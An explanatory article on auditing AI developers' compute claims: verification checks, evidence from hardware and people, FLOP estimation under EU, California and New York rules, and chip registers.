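# Compute hardware standards and neutral third-party infrastructure for auditing AI systems

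## What a compute audit checks, and against whom

In a compute audit, an outside party checks what an AI developer says about its models by examining the machines that trained and ran them. "Compute" means computing power, and it covers both the processors and the amount of calculation they carry out. The idea borrows from financial auditing and nuclear arms control, but it is new, and many of its methods are still designs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

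### The machines

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for AI calculations. The chip sits on a board with its memory, several boards share an enclosure called a server, and fast network links join many servers into a cluster that can work on a single job. A data centre houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers need 25.5 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling.

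The chips do two main kinds of AI work. In training, a program runs a model over vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model performs well. In inference, the finished model answers requests. One training run takes far more calculation than one answer, but models answer so many requests that inference can take more in total. In figures that are now old, Google put inference at 60 per cent of its machine-learning energy use in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Amazon's cloud business estimated it at 90 per cent of its workload. Both kinds of work run on the same chips, so an operator could hide a training run in a large fleet that serves users. Training is also usually over by the time an auditor arrives, so the auditor has to rely on records of it.

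Compute is worth auditing because, according to Sastry and colleagues, it has three properties that the other inputs to a model, data and algorithms, lack. It is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a great deal of power. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others off it. And it is quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations a second each can perform. (They add a fourth advantage, that very few firms make the most advanced chips, which matters mainly for tracking them.) The part of excludability useful to an auditor is that a chip has finite capacity, and one user's share is unavailable to everyone else. An auditor can therefore check whether the declared jobs account for all the available chip-hours. An algorithm has no such limit, because any number of people can use it at once, and the American government failed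 when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Consuming electricity and water also leaves physical traces, but much of the economy uses both. A verifier who tried to account for all electricity would have to examine many activities that have nothing to do with AI.

Even with these checks, some computing can stay hidden. A satellite image may show a data centre but not what runs inside it, and some sites could be underground or inside other industrial buildings. Developers can also spread training across distant sites. Ansari cites start-ups that trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether such methods can keep pace with the largest projects, but they weaken the assumption that serious training happens in one conspicuous place. Compute is also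 only a rough proxy for what a model can do, so confirming that a developer stayed under a compute limit does not establish that the limit was the right one.

### One claim, four checks

In a compute audit, the prover owns or uses the chips and makes a claim about them, and the verifier checks the claim. The prover may be a company or a government, and the verifier may be a public body or a third party. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes both terms from computer security. It is a RAND working paper, not formally peer reviewed, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. In the paper's scheme, the prover first declares which large clusters it owns and what it did with them, including the weights, data and code. The verifier then checks, at agreed intervals, whether the declarations are correct and complete. Because the declarations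 contain trade secrets, the scheme depends on technology that lets the verifier test them without taking them away.

Punishing violations is a separate task from auditing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for most of the world's states, reports apparent violations and leaves enforcement to governments. A prover gains little by refusing to cooperate, since an agreement can treat refusal itself as a violation.

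Baker and colleagues limit this verification to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to protect civil liberties. By their count, 100 high-end gaming processors match 33 H100s, so a verifier policing tens of AI chips would have to know what people do with their gaming computers. The threshold could be much higher, because the largest projects were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

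A developer might tell a regulator, "We trained this model with less than X FLOP, and it passed test Y before release." A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and X is the amount of compute above which a rule applies. If the claim is false, the problem lies either in what the developer declared or in what it left out. A verifier therefore checks for four things, which Baker and colleagues call subgoals: untrue declarations, true declarations that reveal a breach the developer hopes nobody will notice, omissions about machines the verifier knows about, and omissions about machines it does not.

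| Subgoal | Question for the sample claim | What an audit misses if it asks only this |
|---|---|---|
| Declared models and outputs came about as claimed | Did the run in the record produce these weights, and do users' answers come from them? | A truthful record of a breach, such as a release that came before the test; all undeclared work |
| They have the required properties | Does the declared run add up to less than X, and does the declared model pass Y? | A false record: the developer submits one model for testing and serves another |
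| Declared work accounts for all use of known data centres | Do the declared jobs explain everything the chips did? | A forbidden run under a false label, such as "customer requests"; work at unknown sites |
| No hidden data centres exist | Are there large clusters missing from the developer's list? | Any violation at a listed site |

The two halves of the table are easy to treat as alternatives, and they are not. Ansari relays a loophole that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos described. A developer trains a powerful "teacher" model above the threshold and never releases it. It then uses the teacher to train a smaller "student", a shortcut known as distillation, and sells the student. The student's training record is genuine, its FLOP count is below X, and it passes test Y. An audit of the declared run might notice that much of the training data came out of another model, but it would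 find no false statement about the run itself. The teacher comes to light only if someone asks what the developer's other chips were doing or, if the teacher ran at a secret site, whether the list of sites is complete. (Whether the teacher's FLOP should count towards X is a matter for whoever writes the rule.)

A dishonest prover will cheat in the way least likely to be caught, so the weakest check sets the strength of the whole audit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the four checks would catch a violation aimed at them with probabilities of 90, 90, 80 and 20 per cent, and that the last is the check for hidden data centres. The average is 70 per cent, but a prover who builds a hidden data centre has only a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Spending money to raise the first figure from 90 to 99 per cent would not strengthen the audit. Baker and colleagues offer this rule as an approximation,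 and it leaves out two possibilities. Hiding a data centre may cost so much that the prover prefers a riskier but cheaper way to cheat. Small violations can also add up. For example, a prover might hide 0.6X from the accounting at known sites and do another 0.6X at an unknown one, so that neither reaches the threshold but the total exceeds it. To guard against this, they suggest a margin, such as setting each half of the audit to react at X/2.

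Some claims require fewer checks. Verifying a cap on how much compute a company owns requires only the list of clusters and the search for hidden ones, because the cap applies however the compute is used. The first check is enough to verify that a company serves customers the model it advertises and not a cheaper one. The first two checks are enough for the "passed test Y" part of the sample claim, which is a positive statement about one model. The "less than X" part also requires the other two, because it states that something did not happen.

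### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer includes a way to carry out all four checks, so in principle one layer could support an audit alone, and using several would provide redundancy.

- **Security features in the chips:** the AI chips themselves keep or sign a record of what they run, a form of attestation.
- **Network taps:** devices on the cables sample the data that passes between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work.
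- **Analog sensors:** meters record physical signs such as power draw, while trusted machines repeat parts of the declared work.
- **Whistleblower programmes:** employees get a protected channel, and a reason, to report violations.
- **Interviews:** the verifier questions staff and looks for answers that do not fit together.
- **National intelligence:** governments look for violations by their own means, with or without the prover's consent.

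Satellite images, financial audits and cameras in data centres can supplement these methods, but they are weaker. A determined prover can evade each of them, though doing so has side effects. For example, a prover that builds a data centre under water to escape satellites has to hire one of the few companies that know how, and that company's employees can reveal the project.

Baker and colleagues expect that a capable prover could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, whereas the three layers that rely on people need no new hardware and could start on short notice. A near-term audit would therefore depend more on human sources than the literature's focus on chips suggests.

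### Evidence from people

All three personnel-based layers rely on the fact that large AI projects need many people and large groups are bad at keeping secrets. Baker and colleagues counted the names credited in developers' papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The credits probably leave out people who build and guard data centres or work for suppliers.

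Whistleblowers have helped regulators enforce rules in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded them about $600 million in 2023. Awards are 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that a tip helps to bring in, so the tips contributed to at least $2 billion in fines. A hotline would not be enough for AI, because the employer may be watching. Encryption protects messages in transit, but not a person whose employer has compromised their computer or has a camera on their desk. Baker and colleagues propose in-person visits instead. The prover regularly sends its relevant employees to a building that the verifier secures, and everyone stays for the same length of time so that anyone who reports something does not stand out. The verifier can test whether the right people have come by looking at their publications or by asking questions that someone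 in their job should be able to answer. Sending a stand-in would also give the prover one more person who could reveal the deception.

An employee may also hold evidence without recognising it. For example, an engineer who worked on a run for five months may not know that the company declared only two months. The proposal therefore lets employees read the declarations about their own work. The prover loads the text onto a computer in a supervised room, and the employee reads it while representatives of both sides stand where they cannot see the screen. The verifier takes away only a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, to check whether the employee saw the same declaration that the prover filed elsewhere. To discourage invented accusations, the programme could pay rewards only for reports that someone else can confirm.

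How much people can reveal depends on the kind of cheating. A hidden data centre needs builders, guards, chip and power suppliers, and someone in finance to pay for it. A false declaration about a known cluster may need only the researchers and managers directly involved, plus whoever defeats the technical monitoring. The people able to defeat that monitoring may be few enough to identify by name. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and only a handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware. A verifier could plausibly give most of these researchers a chance to speak.

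People reveal information in interviews without meaning to, so interviews can work even if nobody decides to betray an employer. Both sides can agree on the questions in advance to protect trade secrets, and a group that has agreed on a lie must keep its details consistent across many separate conversations. Reliable lie detection would make interviews much more effective, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing it because governments could easily abuse it.

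Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the prover's cooperation by using informants, intercepting signals and hacking computers. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. States already spy on each other, but an international body with the power to spy would be hard to accept. A country with weak intelligence services might still take some comfort from an agreement between the United States and China, because each has a strong motive to catch the other. However, outsiders find intelligence hard to evaluate. An agency may expose its source by showing its evidence, but if it withholds the evidence, other countries have to trust an interested party.

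Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent, but these three seem less so. A small, well-vetted and closely watched team defeats both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and makes recruiting informants harder. Automation also weakens all three, because fewer people know about a project when AI systems do its engineering. Managers and data-centre staff would remain as possible sources. One suggestion is to train the AI systems doing the engineering to report violations, though a person would then have to be trusted not to remove that training. None of the three has an established detection rate in AI.

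### Three kinds of opponent

How strong the evidence must be depends on who might fake it. Ansari sorts possible cheaters into three groups by what they can do to hardware they possess.

A company that wants to avoid reporting duties or licence costs will mostly attack through software. It may alter the firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) or arrange a training run so that monitoring tools misclassify it. Known defences, such as making chips load only software with a valid signature, largely prevent this, and high-end AI chips already have versions of them.

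A well-resourced non-state group working from a permissive country can also physically attack selected devices. It can use commercially available equipment to work out a secret key from tiny changes in a chip's power use, or to disturb the voltage at the right instant so that a check fails. Protecting against these attacks requires extra circuitry, and Ansari doubts that some published designs for governance hardware have left room for it.

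A state has laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wires and rewire it with an ion beam. This work is slow, and doing it to thousands of chips one by one makes little economic sense even for a rich government. The greater danger is a hidden change made at the design office or the factory, because it affects every chip in a production run.

The groups are Ansari's own judgement, and they overlap. A company backed by its government can use the government's laboratories, so an auditor should grade an opponent by its backing rather than its legal form.

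This is why the same evidence can satisfy a domestic regulator but not a rival state. For example, a cloud company's billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Ansari rates them a strong fit for domestic regulation but of limited use for a treaty. A domestic regulator can demand the originals, compare them with other documents and prosecute the cloud company if they are false, and the cloud company usually isn't involved in its customer's lie. A rival state can't rely on these safeguards. If the other government is the prover, or protects the prover, it may be able to order the cloud company to falsify its records to show compliance.

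A signature from a chip raises the same problem. An American regulator may accept that a key installed by Nvidia, an American company, is genuine. A Chinese inspector would have to trust a manufacturer subject to the jurisdiction of the state being inspected, and an American inspector looking at Chinese chips would be in the same position. Baker and colleagues count untrusted supply chains among the severe obstacles to verification through the chips themselves. Whistleblowers may also be harder to protect in an international audit. Courts can protect an employee from retaliation by a domestic employer, but when one state audits another, the party retaliating may control the courts.

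A rival state therefore needs evidence that holds up even if everyone on the other side is lying. That evidence can come from devices both parties have examined, visits by its own inspectors, and tests it can repeat on machines it trusts. Ansari finds that the technical methods best suited to a treaty are also the least developed, with physical inspection the main exception.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof hardware

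Because a state may be able to open any chip it owns, Ansari proposes that hardware that reports on its use be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. Tamper-evident hardware does not prevent interference, as tamper-proof hardware would, but interference leaves a trace, such as a broken seal or a chip that no longer matches its entry in a register. Ansari argues that protection against companies and non-state groups has to make cheating more expensive than compliance, while protection against states has to make cheating visible afterwards.

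The model for compute audits is nuclear inspection. The IAEA keeps accounts of uranium, installs cameras and sends inspectors so that it is likely to detect a diversion, though it does not make diversion physically impossible. When this approach is applied to chips, the effort that physical attacks require helps the verifier. A state that wants a large secret training run has to alter many chips, and the more it alters, the more likely random inspection is to find one.

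Tamper evidence can let a verifier detect large-scale alteration of chips by inspecting a small random sample. In an example with assumed numbers, a state declares 200,000 chips and has altered 2,000 of them, or 1 per cent. The verifier closely examines 300 chips picked at random. Each pick has a 99 per cent chance of being an unaltered chip, so the chance that all 300 are unaltered is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of catching the state, or 78 per cent if an examination recognises tampering only half the time. But if the state needs to alter only 20 chips, the chance of catching it falls to 3 per cent even with perfect examinations. Tamper evidence thus suits rules about large-scale compute and does little against small violations. It also depends on the verifier choosing the sample freely and reaching the chips before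 anyone swaps them.

Tamper evidence, the lower standard, does not reveal a backdoor added at the factory, because nobody tampered with the chip after it was made. Finding one means comparing chips with a trusted design, which is harder than looking for damage. Tamper evidence also supports reporting better than prevention. A verifier still learns something from a log with a broken seal, but a lock meant to stop forbidden work is useless once the owner has broken it. Baker and colleagues therefore ask only for tamper-evident hardware where chips record their work, but for tamper-proof hardware where chips are supposed to block forbidden work.

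Signs of tampering don't prove a violation, since seals can break by accident. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then inspect the suspect site more intensively, and only in extreme cases demand that clusters be switched off during the inquiry. For some unclear findings, the IAEA usually recounts a facility's entire stock, which is slow and expensive and gives the operator a reason to avoid causing doubt.

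The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails in some important ways. Chips give off no radiation, so a border detector will not detect a missing crate of them. The IAEA's system took decades to build and still depends on states' consent. The hardest problem is late detection. Inspectors who learn that uranium has been diverted can hope to recover it and put it back under seal, but a secret training run produces model weights, which the prover may have copied to any number of places by the time an inspector finds the altered chips. More frequent checks shorten that delay, but Baker and colleagues expect the cost to rise roughly in proportion.

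## Measuring the compute used to train a model

The sample claim in the previous section was that a developer trained its model with less than X FLOP. Laws in the European Union and two American states now set values for X, and developers themselves determine whether their models exceed them.

### The laws that set a threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rivals the most advanced models and so poses a "systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), written by outside experts for the European Commission's research centre, describes the consequences. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic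 risk, and the Commission may decide that a model below the threshold does pose one.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these duties include instructions for estimating compute. Under their timetable, the Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

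The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and has been in effect since 1 January 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish a short report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

New York also uses 10^26, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original version defined large developers by their spending on compute, but lawmakers replaced that test with California's revenue figure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both state laws face federal opposition.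 Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required reports from developers whose training runs passed a compute threshold and from companies with clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari says it showed that such reporting is administratively possible, though nobody tested whether a developer could cheat.

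### Two ways to estimate

Tamper-resistant meters that count operations inside a chip are still designs, so developers estimate. They can start from the model or from the machines.

The model-based method needs the number of parameters, P, and the number of training tokens, D. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) For each token, the training program first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, the total is therefore:

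C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the peak speed of each in FLOP/s (H), the share of that peak which they achieve (U, the utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds (L):

C = N × H × U × L

An H100 has a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in training. Chips fall well short of their peak because they wait for data and for the results of earlier steps. According to Erben and colleagues, they usually reach 20 to 60 per cent of it when training language models. At 40 per cent, 16,000 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, they pass the European threshold after about 18 days and reach 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP after about 66 days and 10^26 after about 183.

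Reserving 16,000 chips for two months takes planning, so this developer knows before the first day of training that it will cross the European compute threshold. Erben and colleagues therefore argue that the duty to notify should begin when a company commits its chips to a run, shortly before training starts.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which trained on 16,384 H100s, is a real model close to this example. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for it, and a detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long texts require gives 4.06 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues found a larger gap between the two methods, which differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough public information for the comparison. They recommend that regulators require both estimates and take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), whereas the Commission accepts either estimate alone.

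The methods are also less independent than they look. The standard measure of utilisation divides the tokens a cluster processes each second by the most it could process at peak speed, and that maximum is calculated using the same 6 × P operations per token. If the developer's own utilisation figure goes into the hardware formula, the chip count and peak speed cancel out, and the answer is 6 × P × D again. The hardware estimate is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from elsewhere, such as the range that similar runs achieve.

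An auditor can sometimes rule out a breach of a compute threshold without knowing utilisation. Even at full speed, 16,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers could perform only about 9 × 10^25 operations in 66 days, too few to breach the American threshold.

### What the Commission tells developers to count

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of compute to include and compute to exclude.

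| Kind of work | Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Any calculation that directly updates the weights | Repeating a calculation to save memory |
| Synthetic data (training data that a model generates) | Producing data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Producing data that is publicly accessible |
| Other models | Training weights that the developer merges into the model or uses as its starting point | Training the teacher in distillation, or helper models such as those that score answers |
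| Research and testing | | Exploratory projects, failed data experiments, evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |

The rule on discarded samples can make a large difference to the measured compute. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best ten.

The European Commission asks for an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure, and it expects the developer to document its assumptions. A developer that reports 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have used almost 1.29 × 10^25 and still have followed the instructions. With the permitted error, the true figure for any report above about 0.77 × 10^25 could exceed the 10^25 threshold, so auditors should read the assumptions behind those reports first.

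### Where honest estimates diverge

Chips work faster on less precise numbers. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers typically doubles the peak speed, so a hardware estimate that uses the wrong peak can be off by a factor of two. With 8-bit numbers, the ceiling calculated above would rise, because 16,000 H100s could in theory perform 1.8 × 10^26 operations in 66 days. The auditor could then no longer rule out a breach of 10^26. When jobs in different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues advise using the peak speed for the smallest format, which may overstate the total.

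Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for such models, which would reduce 3.6 × 10^25 operations to about 10^24. But they derive 0.16 from energy use, not from the number of operations. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally at any precision, so the lower figure looks hard to justify in Europe. California's law covers integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so developers there can't argue that integer additions don't count.

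Another error is to count all the parameters of a sparse model. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the formula should include only those active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. Using the advertised total would give a figure ten times too high.

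Failed experiments use chip time but contribute nothing to the final weights. The Commission excludes them from training compute, as do Erben and colleagues, so a company will normally pay for more compute than it declares, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the difference was research. Interruptions to the main run matter less. During Llama 3's training, a chip failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 per cent.

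Experts and regulators disagree over whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would mostly exclude it, because other developers could reuse the data and auditors would struggle to identify it, though they concede that the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the things to count. Generating text takes only the forward pass, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens uses about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule, this compute counts only if the developer keeps the data private, in which case the developer has used four-fifths of the European threshold before it starts training its new model.

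In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from how well they went, and most of the compute can go into the attempts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Producing one move for it to learn from took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. An estimate limited to the training step would miss over 99 per cent of the compute. Their framework includes the attempts, as the Commission's general rule seems to. California's definition covers reinforcement learning but does not specify whether the attempts count.

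Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually adds little compute. Erben and colleagues make an educated guess that it added about 1 per cent for Llama 3 405B. But California adds the compute from later fine-tuning to that of the original run, so a model that starts just below the threshold of 10^26 operations can cross it through updates after its release.

When a developer combines finished models, the compute total can differ tenfold depending on the counting rule. Suppose a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, on the grounds that capabilities do not add up the way compute does. The Commission's instruction to include the compute used to produce pre-existing weights suggests a total of 10^26 FLOP.

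The Commission has settled how to treat the teacher-and-student loophole in distillation. The compute used to train the teacher does not count towards the student's total, but the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data does. New York's rule was initially stricter. Under the 2025 text summarised by Willkie (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model was also a frontier model if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* amendment repealed the article containing this clause and replaced it with one closer to California's law, whose definition has no such clause.

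### Is FLOP the right thing to measure?

Even an exact count of training compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable over time. On one test of school mathematics, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters that rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. This is a narrow test, and small models still seem to reason less flexibly across subjects. More generally, newer models also improve by doing more calculation while they answer, which no measure of training compute includes.

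How fast efficiency is improving at the frontier is uncertain because measuring it would require repeating extremely expensive training runs. Erben and colleagues judged in 2025 that training compute, which was growing four- to fivefold a year, was still outpacing efficiency gains, but they were highly uncertain. As a hypothetical example, if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024 could be matched with about 10^24 in 2026, and the new model would fall below the European threshold.

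As training compute grows, a fixed threshold covers too many models. Erben and colleagues forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

Defenders of thresholds reply that the number only determines which models are examined. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". That remark concerned a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers can estimate compute before a model exists, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. Compute also tracks cost, so a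 threshold mostly burdens companies that can afford the paperwork.

This reply is fairly convincing for the EU, where the Commission can add a dangerous model that the filter missed and a developer can contest its inclusion. It is weaker for California, whose definition leaves out a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations however capable it is. It would not work for a treaty that capped training runs at a fixed amount, because the number would be the rule. A cap would also require more accurate measurement. A regulator choosing models to examine can tolerate an error of a factor of two, but the same error could hide a violation of a cap.

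### Testing a reported figure against chip-hours

To catch a false report, an auditor needs evidence from someone other than the developer, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies' billing and technical data can probably show how much compute a job used and whether it was training or inference. Without access to the customer's code and data, an auditor cannot tell from these records what data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

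Suppose the developer in the worked example reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the true amount and just below the European threshold. The cloud company's bills show 16,000 H100s for 66 days, or about 25 million chip-hours. If all of those chip-hours went to this run, the reported figure implies a utilisation of 10 per cent, half the low end of the usual range. At a normal 40 per cent, the reported run would need only about 6 million chip-hours, leaving about 19 million for the developer to explain.

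Erben and colleagues give a tenfold disagreement between estimates as an example of an implausible one. A tenfold threshold would miss this fourfold understatement. Honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so a twofold gap is a better threshold for asking questions, though it doesn't prove fraud.

The developer will probably answer that the other chip-hours were used for experiments or for serving users. An auditor cannot refute this from the bill alone, because it gives only an upper limit on the size of the run. Technical records help somewhat, since thousands of chips kept busy for weeks on a fast shared network suggest training. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work.

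The auditor can instead ask for an account of everything the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data centre that keeps a register of its jobs, lets an auditor check the entries and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours. A fleet of 16,000 H100s supplies about 140 million chip-hours a year, so the auditor has to account for more than 95 per cent of them to rule out such a run. For a fleet of 100,000, the figure rises to more than 99 per cent. A single falsely labelled job could hide a run that uses less than 1 per cent of the fleet's chip-hours, so an auditor enforcing a low threshold in a very large fleet would need nearly perfect records.

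Checking one cloud company's bills doesn't work if the developer splits the training between several companies. If the developer in the example rents 4,000 chips from each of four companies, each company's records indicate 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. Finding the total of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP requires adding up the records of all four. Training across separate sites is harder because the chips have to exchange so much data, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state evading a treaty to try it, perhaps with about 5,000 chips at each site.

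A regulator could require cloud companies to identify their large customers and report chip-hours to a central office, which would add them up. The regulator would need to know who ultimately owns each customer, since a developer could otherwise hide its total use by renting through several subsidiaries. It would also need foreign cooperation, since about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues.

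Bills are less useful when the developer owns the chips or has close ties to the cloud company, as many leading developers do. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute. The records would still come from the party under audit, so an auditor would need other evidence, such as power-use readings.

### Whether anyone checks yet

Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical check on reported compute, and this appears to hold for the laws now in force or about to take effect. The EU has come closest. The Commission can demand the documents behind an estimate and fine a developer that breaks the rules, so a false report now carries a legal risk that it did not when the Act's duties first applied in August 2025. However, Erben and colleagues point out that comparing a developer's documents with one another will not expose fraud if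 the false figures are consistent across them. To verify compute directly, the regulator or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware, which the Commission's guidelines on estimating compute do not provide for.

California requires developers to report details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The largest developers must also report risk assessments. New York has given a new office in its financial regulator the power to write detailed rules, and the office could in principle ask for chip records.

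A regulator with those records would still need to know how many chips the developer had. The hardware formula, the ceiling on a run and the account of chip-hours all depend on that number, so all three would omit any chips the developer didn't list.

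## Keeping track of chips and where they are

To know how many chips a developer has, an auditor needs inventory records. Each AI chip is registered when it leaves the factory, owners report transfers, and inspectors compare the register with the machines on site. Most parts of such a system come from American export control, which tries to keep the most advanced chips out of China. Auditors can use the same parts, but their task is harder because they need a complete list of the chips that one developer can use, while export officials need to know only that a chip is not in China.

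### Registering chips at the factory

The best place to register chips is where they are made, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks in making AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins an AI processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

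An auditor could check these suppliers' reports against one another. Each chip model carries a fixed number of memory stacks. If the packaging plants report fewer chips than the memory delivered to them would supply, and the spare memory is not in storage, some chips have probably gone unreported.

Koopmanschap and Barten, writing for the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored data centre. Owners could not normally transfer chips out of the system, and a factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. They expect this to be technically sufficient today, because a factory able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide. But they set aside considerable legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. China has its own chipmakers, and Transformer's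 2025 news article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* mentions reported efforts to triple Chinese production of AI chips within a year. TSMC's records would not cover chips made in Chinese factories, so a treaty would need inspectors there too.

### The register and the stock count

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a register that could list each chip's unique identifier, such as a serial number, along with the company that bought it, the site or country where it is installed, and other relevant details. Mobile phones already have similar identifiers, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on a list of stolen devices. Blocking network access would be less effective for AI chips, which can work for years in a building with no outside connection, whereas a phone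 is of little use without a network.

Transfer reports keep the register up to date. If the buyer and the seller both have to file one, neither can misreport a transfer undetected unless they collude or the same party controls both. The auditor can then calculate how many chips an owner should have. Suppose a company declared 16,000 chips in January, received 4,000 during the year, sold 1,500 and scrapped 500. It should have 18,000 in December. If inspectors find 17,400, 600 are missing. The company needs to explain the gap, but at 40 per cent utilisation, 600 H100s would take about 16 months to perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold.

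Auditors should check scrapped chips as carefully as sold ones. A chip that the owner reports as destroyed is left out of every later count, so the auditor should ask to see the scrapped chip or watch it being destroyed.

Spot inspections have to look for both missing and unregistered chips. Inspectors can find missing chips by picking serial numbers from the register and asking to see those chips, and unregistered ones by picking chips on the floor and looking them up. Only the second check would catch an owner who has bought smuggled chips. The sampling arithmetic for altered chips also applies to missing ones, so a small random sample can expose a large shortage but will probably miss a small one.

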